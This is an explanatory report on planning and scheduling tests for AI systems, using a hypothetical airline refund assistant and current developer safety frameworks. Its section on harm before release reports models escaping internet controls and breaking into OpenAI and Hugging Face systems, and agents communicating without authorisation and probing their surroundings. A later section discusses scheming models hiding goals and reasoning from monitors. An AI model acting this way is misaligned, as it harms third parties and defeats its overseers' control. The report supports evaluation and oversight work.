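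AI testers are also likely to narrow their scope when time is short, as Mozilla did. AISI's three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covered only sabotage of safety research. But narrowing is harder to justify for a model than for a browser, because further training can change any part of a model's behaviour. If the supplier trains the model to be stricter about cancellation deadlines, the model could also become worse at handling requests in Spanish or more willing to reveal another customer's booking.

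After each change, the airline could run a small sample of tests from every category and test the risky categories thoroughly, instead of repeating every test at full length. The small samples would catch a large, unexpected change in behavior but could easily miss one that rarely appears.

Interpreting test results can also take time. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, notes that an individual test failure in a machine-learning system doesn't always indicate a bug. The text editor's testers could often confirm a defect by repeating a few steps, but someone testing a language model may need to repeat a test many times and then has to check whether the test itself was at fault.

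Time pressure may also be harder to detect in AI testing. Mozilla's tests were mostly manual, so what it had dropped was fairly clear from the number of test cases and testers. Many AI evaluations are automated, so a rushed team can still run all of them, but with fewer repeats, lower limits on each run or less reading of transcripts. A count of completed evaluations would not reveal these cuts.

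Finally, Mozilla could safely learn from its users because most browser crashes are only a nuisance, and it could send out a fix. This approach can work for an assistant that gives a few customers the wrong opening hours. It is much less acceptable for an assistant that pays refunds to fraudsters, and unacceptable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

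### The missing study

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how test coverage for an AI system changes as a deadline approaches. The practitioner interviews in the previous section don't measure it either.

Two recent studies are relevant, but neither measures the effect of time pressure on testing. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) asked practitioners how much test coverage was acceptable. About 63% chose 70% or higher, while 5% were indifferent. One respondent thought that AI scientists were "less likely to care about good test coverage". These opinions don't show how much coverage the projects had or whether it fell before a release. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) describes an experiment on the effects of using language models, in which 31 master's students wrote tests and looked for defects. All of them had a 60-minute limit,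 so the results can't show how more or less time would have affected their testing.

Mäntylä and Itkonen's method could be adapted to answer the question. A developer could train several known faults into a model, give some evaluators one week with it and others three, and count how many of the faults each group found. The planted faults would also provide a fixed total for measuring coverage, which general-purpose models normally lack. The main obstacle would be finding enough skilled evaluators, since taking part would leave them less time to test models that are about to be released.

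## How can a project plan reserve time for testing from the start?

A team can protect testing by scheduling it first and fitting the building work around it. The team works back from the release date, agrees early which tests the system has to pass, and keeps spare time in a buffer that only the project manager can use. If the buffer runs out, the team drops features instead of tests.

### A 24-week plan

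The airline's original plan for its refund assistant had 18 weeks of building and six of testing, so a 20% overrun in building would have taken 60% of the testing time. The airline could plan the same 24 weeks again by working backward from the end.

The plan reserves week 24 for the release decision and launch preparations, such as rehearsing how to switch the assistant off. Before that, the team needs two weeks to fix one fault and retest. The fix takes two days and the full test run takes five, which leaves some time to diagnose the fault and read the results. The first full test of the release candidate takes another two weeks, with an external evaluator attacking the same version while the airline runs its own tests. The airline also wants a spare week in case the retest reveals a second fault. This makes six weeks in total, so the candidate has to be ready by the end of week 18.

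To protect that date, the airline puts a three-week buffer in front of it. That leaves 15 weeks for requirements, data and building.

| Weeks | Building | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write requirements; rank the features | Write pass conditions; list risks and tests; book experts and the evaluator |
| 3–4 | Prepare data | Check data; build the test environment and first automated tests |
| 5–15 | Build, starting with the most important features | Test every change; run larger tests overnight and at weekends; rehearse the full test |
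| 16–18 | Buffer, then freeze the candidate | Buffer |
| 19–20 | Only diagnose faults | Run the full test; external evaluation |
| 21–22 | Fix what failed | Retest in full |
| 23 | Buffer | Buffer |
| 24 | Prepare the launch | Review the evidence; decide on release |

If the first 15 weeks of work now overrun by 20%, they take 18 weeks and the full test still starts on time. To make room for this, the airline has to plan 15 weeks of work where it used to plan 18. Unless its old estimates contained some padding, it has to promise fewer features at the start.

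### The first four weeks

The team writes the pass conditions together with the requirements. For the refund assistant, they might be:

- no wrong payment in 3,000 two-hour sessions, which puts the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000;
- no refund to a stranger's card during the evaluator's two weeks of attacks;
- no double payment in 300 trials in which the booking system times out;
- accuracy on reworded requests at least 95% of accuracy on the originals.

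A pass threshold written down in week 2 is harder to reinterpret in week 20, when everyone will know the test results and the launch date and will be tempted to decide that 92% is close enough. The team should also record what will happen if the system fails the test, such as a fix and full retest or a launch without the affected feature.

The pass conditions determine what the testers have to build. Here, they need a copy of the booking system that can handle 50 sessions at once and time out on demand. A crude version of the assistant in week 5 is good enough for debugging the tests. A one-day rehearsal around week 12 would show how long a session really takes and whether the automatic grader recognises a wrong refund.

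Outside experts also need notice. If the airline first calls an evaluator in week 17, the evaluator will probably be busy in week 19. Booking in week 1 avoids this, but the candidate then has to be ready when the evaluator arrives. Spacecraft projects have the same difficulty with test facilities. NASA's *Schedule Management Handbook* (2020) describes placing spare time just before major tests to protect the project's slots. The airline's three-week buffer protects the evaluator's two weeks in the same way. Giving the evaluator a practice version in, say, week 14 would also help.

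The freeze at the end of week 18 covers the prompts, the tools, the refund rules, the supplier's model version and the airline's own code. After that date, the team changes the candidate only to fix faults found in testing. A change such as a friendlier apology message has to wait for the next release, because it would put the test results out of date.

### Automated tests on every change

Finding faults while building leaves fewer to discover in week 19. Microsoft worked this way in the 1990s. *How Microsoft Builds Software* (Cusumano and Selby, 1997) is based on two and a half years of observation and interviews with 38 people, including Bill Gates. Developers ran automated tests whenever they added code to the shared version, and each team assembled and tested the whole product every day. Anyone whose change stopped the product from compiling had to fix it immediately. Testers worked alongside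 developers in roughly equal numbers.

A large enough project can't run every test on every change. Mozilla's *Testing Firefox more efficiently with machine learning* (2020) reports that Firefox has about 85,000 test files and more than 90 configurations, and receives nearly 300 sets of changes on an average working day. Running everything each time would mean about 2.3 billion test files a day. Mozilla therefore runs a small selection on each change and the whole collection periodically. If the larger run reveals a new fault, staff remove the change that caused it.

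The airline has far fewer tests, but each one can take much longer, so it needs a similar arrangement:

- Every change triggers 60 short checks, which take a few minutes.
- Overnight, 50 copies of the assistant complete 300 two-hour sessions in 12 hours. If none fails, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100.
- Over a 60-hour weekend run, they complete 1,500 sessions, which lowers the bound to 1 in 500.

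Adding a sentence to the prompt counts as a change, because it can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as new code can. These sessions don't count towards the final 3,000, because they test earlier versions.

A language model's random failures make automated checks harder to interpret. If a sound assistant passes each of the 60 checks 99% of the time, at least one check will fail on 45% of changes, and developers will soon ignore the false alarms. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed check and accept the change if it passes the second time, but this would hide the faults the airline is worried about. If a change makes the assistant pay the wrong amount on one attempt in five, the check fails twice in a row only 4% of the time.

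For payments, it's better to run the check 20 times and raise an alarm if at least two runs fail. This catches the fault that appears in one run in five about 93% of the time, while a sound assistant triggers a false alarm less than 2% of the time. Mozilla has a milder version of the problem because some of its tests can pass or fail on identical code. It too warns that an intermittent failure may still be a real fault.

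### Choosing tests by risk

When there isn't time to run every test, the team has to decide which to run first. Mozilla used to favour the tests that had failed most often, whatever the change was, so an edit to a project description file set off the same tests as a major security feature. Mozilla then trained a machine-learning model on past changes and failures to estimate which tests a particular change was likely to break. This cut the number of test tasks by 70% compared with the old method, and by almost 99% compared with no selection at all.

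These savings are impressive, but Mozilla doesn't report what share of new faults the smaller selection caught immediately. It can tolerate some misses because it still runs the full set of tests periodically. But by the time a missed fault appears, several changes may have gone in, and someone has to work out which one caused it.

Past failures are a poor guide to rare, serious harm. If no fraudster has attacked the assistant yet, the fraud tests have no record of failures, and a method like Mozilla's would probably rank them low. The airline could instead estimate how much loss each hour of testing prevents:

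loss prevented per hour = chance of the fault × cost if nobody finds it ÷ hours of testing

Here is an invented example, which assumes that the tests find any fault that is present.

| Fault | Chance | Cost if missed | Hours of testing | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to a fraudster's card | 5% | $4 million | 40 | $5,000 |
| Wrong refund amount | 20% | $2 million | 120 | $3,333 |
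| Wrong opening hours | 30% | $10,000 | 2 | $1,500 |
| Rude or confusing reply | 40% | $5,000 | 20 | $100 |

With 160 hours available, the airline would test for fraud and wrong amounts. Ranking the faults by likelihood alone would have reversed the order, putting rude replies first and fraud last.

The estimates are guesses, so a team that wants to skip a test can guess a low number. The team should therefore write down its estimates in week 2, before anyone is trying to save time. If a fault could kill someone, its test should be a pass condition, however low it scores per hour. The airline should also keep a few tests in every category.

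### How large should the buffer be?

The airline's two buffers total four weeks. To get that figure, it first listed the tasks most likely to overrun. Connecting the assistant to the booking system and getting it to follow the refund rules could each take two weeks longer than planned. Preparing the data and repairing faults after the full test could each take an extra week.

Adding these up gives six weeks, which is enough even if everything goes wrong. But if the overruns are independent, they are unlikely to all happen in the same project. Herroelen and Leus (2000), in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, describe a method that takes this into account. For each task, the planner makes one estimate that is safe against all the likely delays, and another with no safety in it. The difference, D, is the possible overrun. The buffer is then

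√(D₁² + D₂² + D₃² + D₄²) = √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10 ≈ 3.2 weeks

The squares are there because the variances of independent quantities add up, but their standard deviations don't. A delay in one task often coincides with a normal result in another, so the total varies less than the sum of the separate risks.

Suppose each of the four tasks independently has a one-in-four chance of overrunning by its full amount and otherwise finishes on time. A three-week buffer is then enough 91% of the time. If the tasks instead share a cause of delay, such as a supplier delivering a new version of the model late, either all overrun or none do, and the same buffer is enough only 75% of the time.

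Most projects probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the overruns, the formula becomes

√(10 + 26ρ)

This gives 3.2 weeks with no correlation, 4.2 weeks at a correlation of 0.3, and the full six weeks at 1. Some correlation is likely, if only because the same optimistic people estimated all four tasks, so 3.2 weeks is closer to a minimum than to a cautious figure.

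Splitting the buffer also makes it larger. The three tasks before the freeze need a buffer of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 weeks, and the repairs after it need one more week. The total is four weeks instead of 3.2 because a late building task can no longer use time from the test phase. Keeping the evaluator's slot therefore takes an extra 0.8 weeks.

A simpler rule sets the buffer at half the summed risks, which gives three weeks here. For equal risks, the two methods agree when there are four tasks and diverge as the number grows. With 16 tasks that could each overrun by a week, half the sum is eight weeks, while the square-root method gives four. A cruder rule sets the buffer at half the planned duration. Herroelen and Leus point out that a two-year project could then have a one-year buffer and lose the contract to a competitor.

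*Critical chain buffer sizing* (Tenera, 2008) compared three methods on 15 artificial projects with 30 to 120 tasks each. The half-the-sum rule generally gave the largest project buffers and a simulation gave the smallest. The simulation picks a random duration for each task and calculates the finish date. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the buffer to cover 95% of the results. Tenera developed this simulation method, and real projects are messier than artificial ones. For a plan with only four or five uncertain tasks, the airline would gain more by asking people who have done similar work how late they were than by refining the formula.

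### Who may spend it

The airline could instead give each task its own spare time, but much of it would be wasted. Suppose two consecutive tasks each have a spare week. The first finishes a week early, but the people doing the second are still busy with other work and start on the original date. Their task then takes two weeks longer than estimated, so the project finishes a week late even though it had enough spare time in total.

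This is one of the arguments for critical chain scheduling, which Herroelen and Leus examine. Its supporters also argue that people with a generous deadline start late or find more work to do. They therefore give each task a duration it has a 50% chance of meeting, instead of the usual 80–90%, and move the time they cut into a shared buffer. About half of the tasks will then finish late, and if a manager treats each of these as a failure, people will soon pad their estimates again.

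NASA similarly forbids both hidden cushions in task durations and arbitrary cuts by management. The margin (its word for a buffer) appears openly in the schedule, and the project manager controls it. When the manager releases some of it, the time becomes a task with a defined purpose and a budget. The airline needs such a budget too, because a three-week delay adds three weeks of salaries.

In the airline's plan, a team that needs more time tells the project manager what went wrong and how many days it needs. The manager can use the first buffer for building. Week 23 is only for fixing and retesting, and the building team can't have it under any circumstances.

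NASA goes further and says that margin near the end of a project is not for teams that are just working slowly. Those teams may have to work weekends or extra hours instead. The overtime seems risky for software, since tired developers are likely to add faults just before the final test. NASA's policy is also hard to apply. If the assistant still misreads the refund rules after three weeks of work, nobody can easily tell whether the team was slow or the task was harder than it looked.

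The manager should compare the share of the buffer used with the share of the work finished. If the team has finished five of its 15 weeks of work and used one week of buffer, it is on course to use all three weeks. If it has used two, it is on course to need six, and the manager should act now. Herroelen and Leus describe two thresholds. Managers plan a response at the first and carry it out at the second.

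They also criticise critical chain scheduling for staying focused on the chain of tasks that looked longest at the start. The airline might watch the booking connection closely for ten weeks while the test environment, which once had plenty of slack, falls so far behind that it determines the date of the full test. The manager therefore has to recalculate the longest chain from time to time.

### Does work expand to fill the buffer?

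The obvious objection to any reserve is Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. If everyone knows about the three spare weeks, they may treat week 18 as the real deadline and relax. NASA warns that teams may see a block of margin at the end of a schedule as "up for grabs".

Keeping the buffer out of individual tasks answers part of the objection. A developer whose task is due on Friday can't use the extra weeks without asking for them and giving a reason. But this works only if the manager sometimes refuses, because granting every request has the same effect as setting the deadline three weeks later.

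The objection that work expands to fill the time is also weaker for time reserved for testing, because the extra work is useful to the airline. If the assistant passes every test and the testers use week 23 to run another 3,000 sessions on the same version without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

Spare time may also help an organisation change how it works. *Time to Change* (Staudenmayer, Tyre and Perlow, 2002) combined three field studies of technology-intensive organisations. People in all three had long recognised their problems, but nothing changed until some event disrupted the daily rhythm of work. According to Kuutila and colleagues, one such disruption was buffer time introduced during a project, which allowed people to reassess the project, and more organisational change followed. For the airline, a few quiet days before the freeze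 might give people their first chance to ask why the same kind of refund error keeps coming back. The study doesn't measure whether buffers led to more testing or fewer defects, though.

### Rules of thumb for reserves

Frederick Brooks proposed the best-known division of a project schedule in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on managing software projects. He allotted a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the complete system. A 24-week project would have eight weeks of planning, four of coding and 12 of testing.

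Brooks presented this as a rule of thumb that had worked for some years. The observation behind it is more persuasive than the exact fractions. Most of the conventionally scheduled projects Brooks examined spent half their time on testing, though few had planned to. Many were on schedule until system testing began. By then the project was fully staffed, so each day of delay cost the most, and customers learned of the delay just before the delivery date.

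The airline's plan sets aside five weeks at the end for the full test, repairs and second buffer, fairly close to the six Brooks would give to system testing. Its 11 weeks of building and continuous testing also roughly match his ten for coding and early tests. But the plan has only four weeks for requirements and data, half of what Brooks would give to planning, and this may be its weakest part.

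NASA's figures come from the standards of several of its centres. These standards call for one to two months of margin per year of work before the parts of a spacecraft come together for integration and testing. The rate rises to two to two and a half months per year during integration and testing, when there are also fewer ways to work around a problem. For the airline, this would mean 1.5 to 3 weeks of margin before the freeze and about one week after it. NASA recommends these rates only for early planning and wants projects to check them with a risk analysis as soon as possible.

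Microsoft reserved far more time, with buffers of 20–50% of total project time spread over three or four stages, according to Cusumano and Selby. The teams needed the buffers partly because they expected their plans to change. The features in a specification could change by 30% or more during a project.

| Method | Reserve in a 24-week plan |
|---|---|
| NASA's early planning rates | 2.5–4.25 weeks |
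| Square root of summed squares | 3.2 weeks, or 4 if split at the freeze |
| Sum of all possible overruns | 6 weeks |
| Microsoft in the 1990s | 4.8–12 weeks |

None of these rules comes from a controlled comparison of projects with and without reserves, and Cusumano and Selby say they do not credit Microsoft's success to its methods alone. The rules also come from spacecraft and conventional software. An AI product may well need a larger reserve because its repairs are harder to estimate. If this is the airline's first AI agent, six weeks would be easier to defend than four. After that project, the airline's own records will be a better guide than percentages from other organizations.

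### Cutting features instead of tests

Even a good buffer can run out. If the first 15 weeks of work take 40% longer than planned, they last 21 weeks, three more than the airline has before the freeze. Brooks thought a manager in this position could cut the task formally and carefully, reschedule, or watch the team cut it silently through hasty design and incomplete testing.

Cutting features is much easier if the team has built them in order of importance. Microsoft's teams built the most critical third of the features first and the least critical third last. When a project fell too far behind, they could delete features that few customers would miss. The airline might build refunds for cancelled flights first, then partial refunds, then group bookings. If the plan gives each third an equal share of the 11 building weeks, the last third would take about five weeks at the team's actual pace,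 so dropping it would more than cover the three-week gap.

The airline has to cut features before the freeze, preferably as soon as the buffer figures suggest a problem. Dropping group bookings in week 17 saves little time if the team has already built most of the feature. It also adds some work, because customers will still ask about group bookings and the assistant has to pass them to a person instead of improvising. Microsoft found that cutting features did not work for some products, such as operating systems, where reliability mattered more than features and many features were too closely connected to remove separately.

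The airline can also limit what its AI agent may do on its own. The agent could prepare each refund for staff to approve, or automatically pay only those below $100. Customers still get most of the benefit, and a fault does less damage while the team gathers more evidence. Human approval doesn't fully replace testing, because staff who see hundreds of correct refunds may stop checking them carefully.

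Brooks famously warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In one of the book's examples, three people are a month behind on a four-month job, and the manager adds two more. One of the original three spends a month training them, so three of the five team members contribute almost nothing that month. The product ends up just as late as if nobody had joined. Extra testers are a partial exception, since several people searching separately tend to find more faults than one. But they also need accounts, a working test environment and some knowledge of the refund rules, which the airline can arrange much more easily in week 12 than in week 20.

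If nothing is left to cut, the release date has to move. Brooks quotes a hardware engineer's advice to "take no small slips", meaning that the new schedule should allow enough time to do the work properly without another postponement. If the airline reaches week 18 with its buffer used up and two weeks of essential building left, a two-week delay would leave no room for further overruns before the full test. A four-week delay would restore some of the buffer and give the evaluator a new date that the airline can probably keep.

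## How often should a model be tested while it is still being trained?

Nobody appears to have measured the best interval between tests. A sensible approach is to run short automated tests on checkpoints throughout training, and a longer test whenever the model has changed a lot or is about to get new tools or new users, including the developer's own staff. A company that tests only before public release may find a dangerous ability months after the model first had a chance to use it.

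### Harm before release

Testing a product just before release makes sense if it can't hurt outsiders until then. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a carmaker driving a prototype around its own site, where even a faulty car can't hit a pedestrian in town. By contrast, the post compares AI companies to laboratories that study new pathogens, where an accident indoors can harm people outside. AI companies already use unreleased models for important work, such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be deployed first inside the companies that develop them.

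Theft is another danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a developer can withdraw a model from the public or its staff, but the model can still be stolen once it exists. A test at the end of training comes too late to influence whether the developer creates a model worth stealing.

The clearest case of harm before release happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. A rule requiring testing only before public release would not have applied to that model.

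Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outside evaluators should test models during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. He thinks a smart model with goals its developers didn't intend will already cause harm during training or internal tests, so outside testing that starts just before release is too late.

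Signs of trouble appeared well before July. OpenAI began training the research model in May or June, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. A series of tests could have revealed these increases, but OpenAI found them with monitors it had improved after the incident, so a test at the time might have missed them.

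The incident strongly supports Hobbhahn's claim that harm can start before release. It is weaker evidence that more testing would have prevented the harm, because the harm occurred during a test and after staff had seen warning signs. More frequent tests also give a model more chances to escape, so they need secure test environments and people who will act on an alert. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that none solves the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than its developers.

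Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact.

### What should trigger a new test?

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, such as three months | Easy to plan, and outsiders can check it | The model may have changed enormously or hardly at all |
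| Growth in training compute, such as fourfold | The developer can predict the date | Misses gains from new tools or better prompts |
| A jump on a cheap benchmark | Responds to what the model can do | Chance can cause a jump, and a benchmark may not cover the dangerous ability |
| New tools or permissions | Catches new risks that involve no training | Someone has to decide which changes are big enough |
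| Planned internal deployment | Comes before staff rely on the model | Too late for harm during training or testing |

Changes to a model's tools and permissions are easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the systems around it. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. A developer who removes those protections for an internal test is therefore running a much more dangerous system, but a schedule based on dates or training compute would not trigger a new round of testing. The airline faces a smaller version of this problem when it first connects its assistant to the refund tool, because the assistant can then lose money even if the supplier hasn't retrained the model.

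If a rise in benchmark score triggers a full test, the benchmark needs enough questions to distinguish progress from chance. Suppose a developer gives each week's checkpoint 100 new questions and runs a full test if the score rises by 10 percentage points. If the model's true score stays at 50%, chance will cause a rise that large about 8% of the time, or roughly twice in six months. With 1,000 questions a week, this would almost never happen. Larger samples don't help once a model has saturated the benchmark.

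No single trigger covers every kind of change, so it seems best to use several and test as soon as any one of them is met. The tests don't all have to be equally thorough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for evaluators to check a minor update, but that a significant jump in capability calls for deeper access.

### How long until a model has changed enough?

For a trigger based on growth, a developer can calculate the interval in advance. It needs a capability proxy, meaning a number that roughly tracks what the model can do and is easy to measure, such as effective compute. If the proxy grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years. Setting gᵗ equal to k gives the time in years that k-fold growth takes:

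t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

With g = 10 and k = 4, this is 1.386 ÷ 2.303 = 0.60 years, or about seven months. The proxy grows by a factor of 10^(28/365) = 1.19 during a four-week test, so the developer's newest model is about 19% ahead of the tested model by the end. With a three-day test, the difference is about 2%.

These inputs are illustrative. Fourfold growth was one of the triggers in Anthropic's former policy. Tenfold yearly growth is close to an example in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which compute increases threefold and efficiency improves threefold, giving ninefold growth in a year.

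A fixed calendar interval becomes riskier if AI speeds up AI research. If the rate of progress in the same example doubled, a year would bring 81-fold growth instead of ninefold, and a developer testing every six months would see ninefold growth between tests instead of threefold. To keep testing after every fourfold increase, the developer would have to shorten the interval from about seven and a half months to less than four.

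Even with a steady proxy, a dangerous ability can appear suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the attack 0.5% of the time. Its success rate rises to 8% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 61% at 99%. Abilities can also jump when someone discovers a better prompt or, as in the Hugging Face incident, when agents share what they have learned.

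Anthropic allowed for this in its first policy with a sixfold "scaling buffer", which meant that a model that passed its tests should remain below the danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its safety argument. A developer can respond by choosing a smaller k, which requires more tests.

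### Triggers in current safety frameworks

Anthropic's experience also shows the drawbacks of testing too often. Its first policy, from 2023, called for an evaluation every three months. Anthropic completed one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. If a full evaluation takes four weeks, repeating it every three months uses almost a third of the evaluators' time, leaving less for building new tests.

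In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published Risk Reports. Under the version in force in December 2026, it publishes one every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

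These deadlines apply to publishing an analysis and don't set how often Anthropic tests a checkpoint. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and staff may have been using the model for a while by then. The August 2026 report does describe a review process before internal deployment, which is a better time to catch problems.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company's newer documents tie checks to stages of development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of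 training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called these early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them. Since the Hugging Face incident, it has also required continuous automated monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which includes external evaluations "as appropriate". Anthropic uses the same phrase, and OpenAI promises outside evaluations "when available and feasible". An evaluator can't tell from these phrases when to expect a checkpoint.

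The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, has the broadest list of triggers for testing. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to run the model, or the tools and permissions it has. If a light evaluation reveals something worrying, the developer can extend it or begin a full risk assessment. The developer must complete a full assessment at least before putting the model on the EU market.

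The code sets no fixed interval, in months or compute, between light evaluations. Each developer has to choose its own trigger points and justify them in its safety framework. This flexibility is reasonable because models change at different speeds, but it lets two companies follow the code while testing at very different rates.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could avoid the problem of testing intervals by working inside the company all year. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments by evaluators with employee-like access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where this isn't yet feasible, they suggest periodic reviews, with follow-ups after such events.

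The first trials were much shorter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved. Both companies have since expanded the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors.

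Continuous access would let evaluators prepare tests before a checkpoint is ready and follow a problem from one checkpoint to the next. But it also takes employees' time, and a company may worry about what outsiders will see or publish.

### Early and final checkpoints

Evaluators who can't test all year have to choose which version to test. The final checkpoint is the version people will use, but testing it delays the release, and a serious fault found then may send the developer back to training. Tests on an early checkpoint can run while training continues, which gives the developer time to respond. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and began strengthening its monitoring and security.

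The disadvantage of testing early is that training continues to change the model. An early test can understate what the released model can do. It can also overstate how easily a stranger could misuse it, because refusals come mostly from later training. Evaluators can therefore start slow tests of the model's abilities early, such as trials with human experts, but they need a late version to test the safeguards.

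Testing early checkpoints may also reveal problems that are harder to detect in the final one. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a LessWrong post written for Apollo Research, argues this about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. A scheming model could pass a final test if it avoided visible misbehaviour and its reasoning was too hard for people to follow. It would probably have to learn these skills during training, and its early attempts might be clumsy or appear in its written reasoning. The post gives a more than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in training but much harder to detect at the end. This estimate is a judgement about a problem that, as the post acknowledges, nobody has yet seen emerge in practice, so nobody knows exactly what to test for.

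The post also warns that fixing a problem during training can hide it. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning in a checkpoint and trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning. After many rounds, the final version may look clean because the problem is gone or because the model has learned not to show it, and it is hard to tell which by testing that version alone. The post therefore recommends that evaluators examine the checkpoints, the training data, and a record of what the developer changed and why. Companies will be reluctant to share some of this, so the post suggests starting with old training runs or small samples of data.

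### A long early test and a short comparison

A reasonable compromise is to give evaluators an early checkpoint for several weeks, then the release candidate for a few days to check whether anything important has changed. AISI did this on a small scale with Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a developer will finish training at the end of week 24 and wants to release the model two weeks later. If a four-week test starts at the end of week 16, the results arrive with four weeks of training left, which may be enough time to fix a problem. But at the illustrative growth rate of tenfold a year, the final checkpoint will be about 42% ahead of the tested one on the proxy. Starting the test at the end of week 20 would reduce the difference to 19%, but the results would arrive just as training ended.

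The short comparison has to cover this gap, and it can easily miss a moderate change. Suppose the early checkpoint completed 3,000 trials without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Evaluators then have time for 300 trials on the release candidate:

| True failure rate of the release candidate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
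| 1 in 500 | 45% |
| 1 in 200 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |

If the failure rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the evaluators will probably see no failures and may conclude that nothing has changed. Seeing a failure wouldn't prove that the model is worse, since a model whose failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of producing one in the same test.

Evaluators can get more from a few days by choosing the trials carefully. To detect improvements in hacking, they could rerun tasks that the early checkpoint solved about half the time, because a change in ability will show up sooner on these than on tasks it always solved or always failed. They could also try a few much harder tasks, in case the model has gained a new ability. The developer can help by telling them what it changed, for example that it added training on long coding tasks.

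The comparison will still miss some changes. The release candidate may have become better at recognising the old tests. Prompts that brought out the early checkpoint's full abilities may work less well on the release candidate, making it look weaker than it is. The developer may also change the model again afterwards, or release it with tools that the evaluators never tried.

Even a comparison that works can come too late to be useful. If evaluators find a large difference two days before release, they won't have time to work out the cause. The developer and evaluators should therefore agree in advance how large a difference would require another full test, and the schedule should include enough time to run it.

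## When should test results delay training, internal use or release?

A developer should delay the next step if a test fails or if the tests for that step are unfinished. Delaying for unfinished tests is harder, because nobody can point to a specific fault. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training, internal use and releases, sometimes after an incident and sometimes because their safeguards weren't good enough.

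### How a gate works

The airline's refund assistant reaches its release gate in week 24. To pass, it must meet the conditions set in week 2, including 3,000 sessions without a wrong payment. One named person should make the decision, preferably someone who can refuse the launch and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The airline's head of payment risk would be a better choice than the project manager, who has spent months promising people a launch.

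The airline should also agree in advance what that person may decide:

| Evidence in week 24 | Decision |
|---|---|
| The assistant met every condition | Proceed with the launch |
| It passed the fraud tests, but the payment run is unfinished | Restrict it: staff approve each refund |
| It paid one customer twice | Fix the fault and repeat the full test |
| Similar payment faults return after several fixes | Stop and reconsider the design |

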